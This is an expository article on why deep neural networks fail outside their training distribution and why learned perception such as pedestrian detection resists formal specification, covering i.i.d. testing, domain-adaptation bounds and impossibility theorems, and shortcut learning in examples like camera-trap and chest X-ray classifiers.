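# Why deep learning is brittle outside its training distribution, and why learned perception cannot be fully specified in advance

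## Learned perception and formal specification: the basic terms

Deep learning is a method of building software from examples. To build a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, engineers collect images in which somebody has marked the pedestrians, rather than writing down what a pedestrian looks like. A computer then adjusts a large mathematical function, called a deep neural network, until its outputs match the marks. Networks made this way recognise speech, read medical scans and monitor the road for driver-assistance systems. Hand-written programs do these jobs much worse.

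A network that scores very well on images like its training images can do badly after a change that would hardly trouble a person, such as a new camera, another hospital's scanner, or snow on the ground. Brittleness, a well-known weakness of the method, is a large loss of performance under a change of conditions that leaves the task unchanged for a competent human. A specification is a precise statement, independent of the implementation, of which outputs are correct for which inputs. Engineers can write one for much conventional software and check the program against it, but pedestrian detectors go into cars without one. Both the brittleness and the lack of a specification arise because a detector can be trained on examples of pedestrians without a definition of a pedestrian.

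### Learning from examples

The simplest detector takes one image and returns yes or no. Its input, $x$, is a list of numbers that describe the pixels. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, in a driving simulator and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK's camera has a resolution of 752 by 480, so each input covers 360,960 pixels. The label, $y$, is the right answer for the image and usually comes from a person who looked at it.

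The network is a function $f_w$ that turns $x$ into an output through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. The subscript $w$ stands for the weights, which are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. There are typically millions of them, and changing them changes the function.

Training also needs a loss, $\ell$, which measures how wrong an output is. The crudest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. In practice, engineers prefer a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. If the network assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, a common choice is $-\ln p$, which is large for confident mistakes. It is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01.

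Given $m$ labelled examples, training is a search for the weights with the lowest average loss. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda R(w)$$

The sum is the average loss over the training set. The extra term $\lambda R(w)$ is a penalty that favours simpler functions and can be ignored for most purposes. The usual search procedure is stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes which way to change each weight to lower the loss on that batch, moves all the weights a little in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times.

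The formula refers only to a finite list of images and their labels. "Pedestrian" appears in it only as the value of some $y_i$. Any set of weights that reproduces the labels gets a low loss, whatever image features the resulting function depends on.

### The i.i.d. test

A low training loss is weak evidence that a detector is good, because a function with millions of weights can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. The standard remedy is to split the labelled data at random, train on one part and measure the error on the other. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

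Splitting the data at random makes both parts samples from the same probability distribution, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. This distribution, from which the training examples are assumed to come, is the training distribution, $D$. A test on fresh examples from $D$ is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test.

What an i.i.d. test estimates has an exact definition. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the empirical error, which is the average loss on the test examples, from the expected error,

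$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

which is the average loss over the whole distribution, as if one could test forever. They give the conditions under which the empirical error is a valid measure of the expected one. The test data must be independent of the network, so nobody may train on them. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution. And there must be enough of them.

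A fairly small test set is enough. With the 0-or-1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the two errors differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on $n$ test examples at $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For 10,000 images and a margin of two percentage points, that is less than one in a thousand. The bound does not depend on the network's size or how it works. This is a strong guarantee for such a simple procedure, which largely explains why the field relies on it.

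The guarantee also applies only to $D$. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the i.i.d. test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. Suppose one detector is right on every image, and another is right on every image except those of pedestrians at night, where it is always wrong. If such images make up one in a thousand under $D$, the second detector still has an expected accuracy of 99.9 percent. If $D$ contains no night images, the two detectors get identical scores on every i.i.d. test, however large, and the scores give no reason to prefer either one for a car that drives after dark.

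As Geirhos and colleagues point out more generally, i.i.d. tests cannot distinguish between decision rules that agree on i.i.d. data. D'Amour and colleagues observed this in practice when they trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. The networks got equivalent i.i.d. scores but behaved differently on tests outside the training distribution.

Many networks do tolerably well on data from other distributions, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than the i.i.d. score. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that, as a matter of logic, a measured score supports a wider conclusion only together with additional assumptions, which somebody has to state and defend. The most common unstated assumption is that the data met in use will resemble the training data. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict how networks will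 perform on unfamiliar data, opens by observing that deep learning's performance depends heavily on this resemblance. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs and labels met in use.

### Preconditions and postconditions

Engineers who need more assurance than tests can give can use an older practice, in which they write down what the program must do and then prove that it does it.

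The usual form has two parts. A precondition $P(x)$ states which inputs the program has to handle. A postcondition $Q(x, f(x))$ states how the output must relate to the input. The program is correct if

$$\text{for all } x:\quad P(x)\Rightarrow Q(x,f(x))$$

Faria and Abreu (2023), in *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment*, illustrate this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The keyword "requires" introduces a precondition, and "ensures" introduces a postcondition. Their first example is whole-number division of $n$ by $d$. The precondition is $d>0$, and the postcondition is that the quotient $q$ and remainder $r$ satisfy $qd+r=n$ and $r<d$. If a caller passes $d=0$, the postcondition is not guaranteed.

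Sorting is the better example, because it looks like a task with some content to it and its specification still fits on a line. The precondition asks only for a list of items that have an order, such as numbers. The postcondition has two clauses:

- each element of the output is less than or equal to the next one;
- the output contains exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times.

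Neither clause is enough alone. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, and a program that returns its input untouched satisfies the second. Together they settle everything. Faria and Abreu include a proof that two sorted lists with the same elements must be identical, so for each input exactly one output is correct. For the list 9, 3, 6, 9 it is 3, 6, 9, 9. The specification is complete: no question about what the routine should return remains open. (Records that share a sort key, such as two customers with the same surname, need one more clause about which comes first.)

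The same specification can also be met by different methods. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (Drămnesc, Jebelean and Stratulat, 2026) proves three versions of one sorting algorithm, from a slow and obvious one to an efficient one, against the same two clauses. The algorithm pulls a sorted part out of the list, recursively sorts the remainder, and merges the two. The remainder is always shorter than the original list. So if the algorithm is correct on all shorter lists, and merging preserves both order and elements, it is correct on this list too. By induction, it is correct on lists of every length.

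No amount of testing could do that, since there are infinitely many lists. The extra work is moderate. Faria and Abreu's insertion sort has 13 lines of ordinary code and 31 lines of specification and hints for the prover, and Dafny checked the 90 resulting proof steps in about a second. The practice also extends beyond textbook routines. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that it meets its formal specification.

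A proof covers only the property in the specification. *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (Hiep, Maathuis and colleagues, 2019) reports that TimSort is the default sorting routine in Java, Python and Android, and that researchers trying to verify it found a bug that could crash the program. The researchers fixed the Java version and proved that it never reaches outside its array, but they did not prove that it sorts, as *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) points out. The property they proved is a partial specification, a formal constraint that every correct implementation must meet but that does not fully determine its behaviour. Partial specifications are useful, but a program can satisfy one and still return wrong results.

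### System, environment, property

A sorting routine takes an input and returns an output, and its precondition can state everything it needs from the outside world. When a program controls a machine, however, its outputs change the inputs it receives next. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the general verification procedure, which takes three inputs: a model of the system $S$, a model of its environment $E$, and the property $\Phi$ that the system should have. A program called the verifier determines whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ when it runs in $E$. If it does, some tools also produce a proof that others can check. If it does not, the output normally includes a counterexample, which is a particular run that violates $\Phi$. Engineers often learn more from a counterexample than from confirmation that the property holds.

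*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) gives examples of systems and their environments. For a device driver, the environment might be a model of the operating system. For a self-driving car, it is traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. A modeller can hope to cover everything an operating system may do because it is a human artefact with documented behaviour, but there is no such documentation for pedestrians.

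So verification, like i.i.d. testing, yields a conditional guarantee. The test result holds for data from $D$, and the proof holds for environments that fit $E$ and inputs that satisfy $P$. Because $E$ and $P$ are written down, an engineer can ask whether a new situation falls under them, whereas $D$ is available only as a set of examples. Wing proposes combining the two practices by also giving the verifier an explicit description of the data, including the unseen data, which raises the problem of how anyone could trust such a description.

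### A pedestrian detector and an emergency brake

An automatic emergency braking system has all these parts. A camera behind the windscreen takes a picture, a network looks for pedestrians in it, and a controller uses the network's output to decide whether to brake. Braking changes the car's position and speed, which changes the next picture.

SMIRK is a small and unusually well-documented system of this kind. A radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the system sends the latest camera image to the detector, a network from the widely used YOLO family. If the detector finds a pedestrian, further software checks that the image does not look unfamiliar and that the detection is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes with full force. Borg and colleagues identify two dangerous errors. The system may miss a pedestrian,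 in which case the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, and the driver then has no chance to intervene.

Borg and colleagues simulated 4,928 scenes in which one of eight human figures crosses the road or walks along it, using software that generated both the images and their labels. They trained the detector on scenes with three of the figures and kept the scenes with the other five for testing. This is a somewhat harder test than a random split because every person in the test images is new to the network, though the road, lighting and rendering style stay the same.

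A verifier needs a system $S$, an environment $E$ and a property $\Phi$. Here, all the weights of $S$ are available, and $E$ is a road with people on it. For $\Phi$, SMIRK's top requirement is that the car shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This requirement applies to the whole car, so the detector needs its own property, in the form $P(x)\Rightarrow Q(x,f(x))$, where $x$ is a single image.

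One candidate for $P$ is "$x$ is an image of 752 by 480 pixels". A programmer can easily write that down, but it admits every pattern of random noise as well as every real street. "$x$ is an image that this camera could take on a country road in clear daylight" is closer to what the engineers want, and it matches the conditions for which they designed SMIRK. But it describes roads and weather, and the program receives only pixels.

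The obvious candidate for $Q$ is "$f(x)$ is yes if and only if $x$ shows a pedestrian". SMIRK's requirements for the detector include targets of 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres and at most 7 percent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres. These rates are calculated over labelled images, so someone or something must already have decided which images show a pedestrian. The requirements also reflect decisions about who counts as a pedestrian. They cover people in upright poses, and the designers did not intend SMIRK to work for a person sitting or lying on the road.

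"Sorted" can be defined by comparisons between neighbouring numbers, which a machine can carry out without any information about the purpose of sorting. An equivalent definition of "shows a pedestrian" would have to be a condition on 360,960 pixels. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry asked how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. Five years later, in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) was still asking how to specify "a car", an easier object.

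## What it means to be outside the training distribution

A detector trained on daytime images faces a distribution shift when it is used at night. So does a detector trained in a town with few children and then used in a town with many. To predict or fix the resulting errors, an engineer needs to know what kind of shift has occurred.

Let $P_S(x,y)$ be the training distribution, also called the source, and $P_T(x,y)$ the distribution in use, called the target. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write a distribution shift as $P_S(x,y)\neq P_T(x,y)$. This covers a great deal, since no two weeks of driving have exactly the same distribution. Finer distinctions come from the two ways of factorising the joint distribution:

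$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the frequency of each image and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a label given the image. In the other factorisation, $P(y)$ is the frequency of each label and $P(x\mid y)$ is the distribution of images with that label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines covariate, label and concept shift as changes in one factor while the other factor in the same factorisation stays fixed.

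### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for any given image stays the same, but dark images become common. A network that labelled every possible image correctly would lose no accuracy, but real networks do, because errors on images that were rare in training added little to the training loss.

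In label shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ does not. Pedestrians look much the same beside a motorway as in a shopping street, but there are far fewer of them. The shift can be extreme in medical data. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Suppose some appearance is three times as common among malignant masses as among benign ones. If only the rate of malignancy differs, a mass with that appearance has a 72 percent chance of being malignant at Duke and a 52 percent chance at Emory.

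In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same image can get a different label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes health centres in one international project that might grade scans on slightly different scales. Pedestrian detection has the same problem. SMIRK's designers did not count people who are sitting or lying down as pedestrians. If another data set labels them as pedestrians, no detector can be right under both rules. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the data again.

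Subpopulation shift concerns groups within the data. If $g$ stands for the group, then

$$P(x,y)=\sum_g P(g)\,P(x,y\mid g)$$

and only the proportions $P(g)$ change. Emory's patients, for instance, were younger than Duke's. Such a shift can do a lot of harm without a single new kind of image. The detector that scored 99.9 percent while missing every pedestrian at night would drop to 75 percent in a taxi that works nights, if such images made up one in four there.

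Finally, the target may contain inputs of a kind the source never produced. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car developed for Europe encountering a Chinese traffic sign. They call the arrival of a new class "label shift", a term most writers reserve for a change in class proportions. Reweighting, a standard correction for covariate shift, cannot help with inputs of a new kind. It weights each training example by $P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, so that examples more common in the target than in the source have more influence, but the training set has no examples of the new kind to weight.

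Real shifts usually mix these types. A car built for American roads and imported to Britain encounters different vehicles, weather and road layouts all at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks, and it analyses combinations of the two.

The joint distribution can be factorised as $P(y)P(x\mid y)$ or $P(x)P(y\mid x)$, and algebra alone cannot determine which factor will stay stable. Castro and colleagues suggest using cause and effect to decide, by asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. Retouching a photograph of the skin would not change a biopsy result, so the disease causes the image, and it is reasonable to expect $P(x\mid y)$ to hold steady as the disease becomes more or less common. A tumour outline that a radiologist draws on a scan does depend on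 the pixels, so $P(y\mid x)$ is the better candidate for stability. Pedestrian detection has elements of both cases, because a person on the road causes the image but the training label usually comes from somebody who looked at it.

### Brittleness, inaccuracy and sensor failure

A model is brittle if its performance drops sharply under a change that would not trouble a competent human, so establishing brittleness requires measuring performance both before and after the change. A detector that finds 60 percent of pedestrians by day and 59 percent at night is inaccurate but not brittle. One that finds 97 percent by day and 60 percent at night is brittle, provided that people still find nearly all the pedestrians in the same night images.

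For a fair comparison, the people must look at the camera's images rather than the road. If mud covers the lens, a driver can see the pedestrian through the windscreen, but nobody could find the pedestrian in the picture. The fault lies with the sensor, because the information never reached the network. Hodge and colleagues list blurred images from a faulty camera among the causes of covariate shift, which is statistically correct because $P(x)$ has changed. Whether the resulting errors count as brittleness depends on the blur. If a slight blur greatly reduces the network's accuracy but doesn't affect people's, the network is brittle. A heavier blur reduces the accuracy of both, and the useful measure is the difference between the two reductions.

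Liu and colleagues describe a clear case of brittleness, in which a classifier trained on photographs of chairs and bicycles struggles to recognise them in paintings, though people do so easily. Concept shift, where the labelling rule changes, does not test brittleness because it changes the task for people as well. The comparison with people also requires them to be competent at the task. A European driver may misread a Chinese sign, so a mistake there by a detector trained on European signs is weak evidence of brittleness.

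There is no agreed threshold for a "large" loss. Calling a network brittle also makes little sense without naming the change in conditions, because the same network may perform well in rain and badly in snow.

### A familiar object in a new place

Suppose the training data include many pedestrians and many snowy roads, but no pedestrian on a snowy road. Is a photograph of one outside the training distribution?

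Whether a photograph is outside the training distribution depends on how it is described. Almost every new photograph differs from every earlier one in some pixels, so any single image has a probability of about zero under any distribution. The question therefore makes sense only for a description that many images share. A photograph of a pedestrian on snow is ordinary under the description "contains a pedestrian", but if the training distribution included no pedestrians on snow, it had probability zero under the description "contains a pedestrian on snow". Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on the detector. The photograph is new to a detector whose output depends on the colour of the ground, but not to one that responds only to the shape of the figure.

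The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) needs a stated difference between two distributions, such as "the same streets, with snow", and a stated reference for what the input is outside of. Hodge and colleagues separate the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate, from the part of it that the network has actually learned. For a European car, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may never have learned that sign if it had only a handful of training images.

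### The convex hull of the training data

A geometric definition would avoid this dependence on descriptions, and a well-known one uses the convex hull of the training images. The hull contains every image that can be made by averaging the training images pixel by pixel, with non-negative weights that add up to one. A new input counts as interpolation if it is inside the hull and as extrapolation if it is outside. This definition fits the common belief that networks are reliable between their training examples and unreliable beyond them.

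Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that nearly every new input is outside the convex hull of the training data. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training images, so it can't be brighter at any pixel than the brightest of them. A new image that is brighter than all of them at even one pixel is therefore outside the hull, and this could happen at any of 360,960 pixels. The paper also cites a theorem about points spread uniformly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to zero if $N<2^{d/2}/d$, and to one if $N$ is larger. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

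Real photographs are not spread uniformly through a ball, so "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" also tests them. One experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the 512 internal features that a trained network computes for each image. With ten randomly chosen features, 90 percent of the test images lay inside the convex hull of a million training images. With 20 features the share fell to 26 percent, and with 30 to 1 percent.

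Those test images came from the same collection as the training images, so almost every input in an ordinary i.i.d. test is outside the hull. Since networks still do well on such tests, leaving the hull cannot be what makes them fail, and their success on new images is not interpolation in this literal sense.

This result does not show that networks cope with new distributions. The convex hull of the training images depends on where a particular sample happens to lie, whereas a distribution shift is a change in what occurs and how often. A new image from the training distribution is normally outside the hull. The average of two training photographs of streets is inside it by definition, yet looks like a double exposure that no working camera on the car would produce. The difference between i.i.d. and OOD tests therefore remains. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*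 (2020) had already observed that in high dimensions even i.i.d. generalisation requires leaving the hull.

Whether test images fall inside the hull of the training data also depends on the coordinates used. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer to between 2 and 16. Four or eight were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images were inside the hull. Closeness to individual training images predicted correct answers better than hull membership did. The networks were small, and both data sets (handwritten digits and tiny photographs) had ordinary i.i.d. test images, so the experiment doesn't provide evidence about distribution shifts. It does suggest that distance from the training data is a better predictor of accuracy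 than hull membership, if a suitable space for measuring that distance can be found.

### What web-scale training leaves outside

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes how developers train these models on millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web. A collection that large raises the question of whether anything is still outside the training distribution.

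Large and varied training data from the web leaves far fewer kinds of scene unseen, and surely includes a pedestrian in the snow. But a distribution also includes how often each kind of scene appears, which on the web depends on the pictures people chose to take, keep and publish. A car's camera records everything in front of it, including the dull and badly lit moments that people rarely upload. A web-trained model in a car therefore still faces covariate and subpopulation shift, even if every type of scene appears somewhere in its training data. The measured accuracy losses give some evidence of how far such training protects a model in practice.

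Some inputs are not in any dataset yet, such as images of a type of vehicle that goes on sale next year. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the web as a very large but fixed domain, with inputs that fall outside it. It gives the example of a model trained on five-digit addition, which can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers.

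### A bound on the error after a shift

The most widely used theorem on the subject comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It compares distributions only in ways that matter to the rules a learner might choose. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of available rules, such as all the functions that one network can compute with different weights. For every rule $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

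$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_S,P_T)+\lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the rule's error rates on the source and the target. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ depends only on the images. Any two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs of rules. The joint error, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves, and $h^*$ is the rule that achieves it.

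Suppose a detector is wrong on 2 percent of daytime images, half the divergence between day and night is 0.10, and the best joint rule is wrong on 1 percent by day and 2 percent at night. The bound on the detector's error at night is then

$$0.02+0.10+0.03=0.15$$

The proof takes three steps, and the same numbers show how it works:

1. By day the detector is wrong on 2 percent of images and $h^*$ on 1 percent, so the two can disagree on at most 3 percent.
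2. At night their rate of disagreement can be at most 10 points higher, which makes 13 percent.
3. Since $h^*$ is itself wrong on 2 percent of night images, the detector can be wrong on at most 15 percent.

This is an upper bound, and the true error may be far lower. An engineer can estimate the divergence without any target labels by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, the divergence is small. With finite samples, the theorem adds a term that grows with the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of its complexity. For a VC dimension of a million and a million images from each side, this term is more than 20, too large to be informative, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. For large networks, the theorem is therefore more useful for explaining where error comes from than for estimating its size. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*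 (2026), a robotics paper, uses it this way, as "a structural analogy".

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises existing theory for assuming that each input has one fixed label, even though a blurred shape in the distance might be a person or a post. The criticism does not quite apply to Ben-David and colleagues, who already allow the label to be a probability.

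*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the source error from the bound by changing the training goal. For every rule $f$ in the class, the detector should disagree with $f$ on target images no more often than $f$ is wrong on the source. The detector would then disagree with $h^*$ on at most 1 percent of night images. Since $h^*$ is wrong on 2 percent of night images, the detector would be wrong on at most 3 percent, which is $\lambda$. A learner generally cannot reach this goal exactly, and the shortfall brings back a divergence term. If that term were again 0.10, the ceiling would fall from 0.15 to 0.13. The joint error $\lambda$ remains, and Stavropoulos notes that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

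### Why no method can promise success

The joint error $\lambda$ includes the error of $h^*$ on the target, which can't be computed without labels, and unlabelled images can't replace them. Suppose that night images from two towns, A and B, contain a glowing upright shape that never appears by day. The shapes are people in reflective vests in town A and marker posts in town B, but the daytime data and the unlabelled night images are the same for both towns. Suppose also that every rule in $\mathcal{H}$ that works by day labels these shapes "pedestrian". Then $\lambda$ can be close to zero in town A, while in town B any rule that works by day is wrong on every one of the shapes. No calculation from the available data can distinguish the two cases.

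No learning method can be right about the glowing shapes in both towns, whatever rules it can choose from. A method that receives the same data in both towns produces the same detector, and whatever that detector answers for a glowing shape is right in one town and wrong in the other. If the shapes appear in 20 percent of night images, the error rates they cause in the two towns add up to 20 percentage points, so the detector's error rate on night images is at least 10 percent in at least one town. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise states that methods that try to make source and target inputs look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information.

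*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves a general version. It considers three assumptions: that the two input distributions are similar, that some rule in the class does well on both, and that $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. If either of the first two is dropped, no method without target labels is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining assumptions. The third, the popular assumption of pure covariate shift, therefore gives little protection. It holds in both towns, since the shapes never appear by day and no label changes. The paper also shows that weighting training examples towards the target can greatly improve the result in one task and badly damage it in another that the available data do not distinguish from the first.

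More data of the same kind does not remove the problem. Yang and colleagues prove that learning can fail however small the set of rules and however large the training set, because some split between training and test inputs defeats it for some correct rule. Two rules that differ on a single kind of input are enough, if that kind is left out of the training data. A guarantee therefore holds only for a particular set of rules and a particular way of dividing the inputs. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target distributions are related, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

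These are all worst-case results. They show that any promise that a detector will work after a shift depends on an assumption about the target that the training data cannot confirm. They do not imply that detectors usually fail after a shift, since most towns are not the worst case.

### Guarantees under weaker promises

One response is to let the learner reject the target data instead of producing a detector. In the framework that Stavropoulos extends, the learner sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must accept when the two input distributions are identical. A learner could reject both towns because of the glowing shapes. But when it accepts, its guarantee still includes $\lambda$, so it can miss a change in the labelling rule. Rejecting single images at run time also has limits, including one set by a no-free-lunch theorem in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution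 (OOD) Detection* (2025).

Another response is to assume that new places resemble old ones statistically. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat each place as a random draw from a family of places, and assume that one rule does reasonably well in all of them. They show that a learner can then do well in nearly all the other places after sampling a finite number of them, provided its set of rules is learnable in the ordinary i.i.d. sense. That number grows at most roughly in proportion to the VC dimension of the set. The learner needs data from that many different places, and extra images from one place cannot substitute for images from another.

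Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop the assumption that places are random draws. Their example is a diagnostic tool trained at large hospitals for use in remote clinics. If all the hospitals serve identical populations and the clinic's population is very different, no absolute guarantee is possible. They can still give a relative guarantee that the tool will do nearly as well at the clinic as the worst rule that passed at every hospital. This guarantee is useful only if the hospitals were varied enough to eliminate the bad rules.

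They also find that, in the worst case, labelled cases from the clinic do not reduce the amount of hospital data needed until there are enough clinic cases to learn from those alone. Measuring an existing detector's error takes much less data, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to the target as well as to the source. A random sample of 10,000 labelled night images is enough to estimate the detector's error at night closely, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

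## Statistical shortcuts and perceptual concepts

Testing a detector on a labelled sample of night images gives its error rate at night, but does not show which properties of an image its answers depend on. An engineer who knew those properties could predict where else the detector will fail. Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a network might learn by which tests each rule passes, and illustrate the scheme with a very small experiment.

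### Stars and moons

Researchers trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so they had fewer white pixels. Shape, location and pixel count therefore all predicted the label. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned to tell stars from moons by location.

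Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets, from the widest to the narrowest:

- All possible rules, including useless ones such as "star if any pixel is white", which gives the same answer for every picture.
- Rules that fit the training images. Some of them overfit, which means that they fail on new images from the same distribution.
- Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. Shape, location and pixel count all belong here.
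- The intended rule, which also works on OOD tests. For stars and moons it is shape.

A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on i.i.d. tests but fails on OOD tests where the intended rule succeeds. Each OOD test exposes only some shortcuts. For example, a test with random positions exposes a rule based on location, but a test with random sizes is needed to expose one that counts pixels.

Nothing in the training images identifies shape as the right answer. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an article for general readers, some of the same researchers point out that location is an equally valid solution, so there is no reason to expect the network to learn shape. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this would have ruled out the location rule. The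 training process also favours some rules over others, often the simpler ones. Which rule counts as the shortcut depends on what the network is meant to do, so shape would be the shortcut for an engineer who needed a position sensor.

Animals also learn shortcuts. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, describe a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls, but could no longer do so once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

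### Backgrounds, hospitals and textures

The best-known example in computer vision is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a few photographs to a commercial image-tagging service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99 percent confidence. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" and "seashore" but no animal.

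The cow example illustrates the problem, and Beery and colleagues measured it with images from camera traps, which are automatic cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The researchers trained a network on images from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites in the same region. It misclassified 19 percent of the animal images from the familiar sites and 41 percent of those from the new ones.

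They also repeated the experiment with images cropped to the animal, which removed most of the scenery. Both error rates fell by more than half, to 8 percent at familiar sites and 20 percent at new ones. But the error at new sites was still 2.4 times the error at familiar ones, so scenery cannot be the whole explanation. The sites also differed in camera type, lighting and viewing angle. *WildIng* (2026) combines these images with photographs from the Serengeti to test recognition across continents.

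In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

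Pneumonia was the label on 34 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2 percent of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image therefore achieves an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set, without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from both institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

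Later accounts often merge the two networks. The Gradient, for instance, describes the pneumonia classifier as looking only at the tokens. The second network proves only that the information was available. The evidence that pneumonia networks used it comes from another experiment, in which Zech and colleagues changed how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They put together sets of 20,000 patients, with pneumonia in 5 percent of each set overall:

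| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor, the internal score rose and the external score fell. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays had a pneumonia label. Still, an AUC of 0.73 with equal pneumonia rates is well above guessing, so these networks had learned something besides the hospital.

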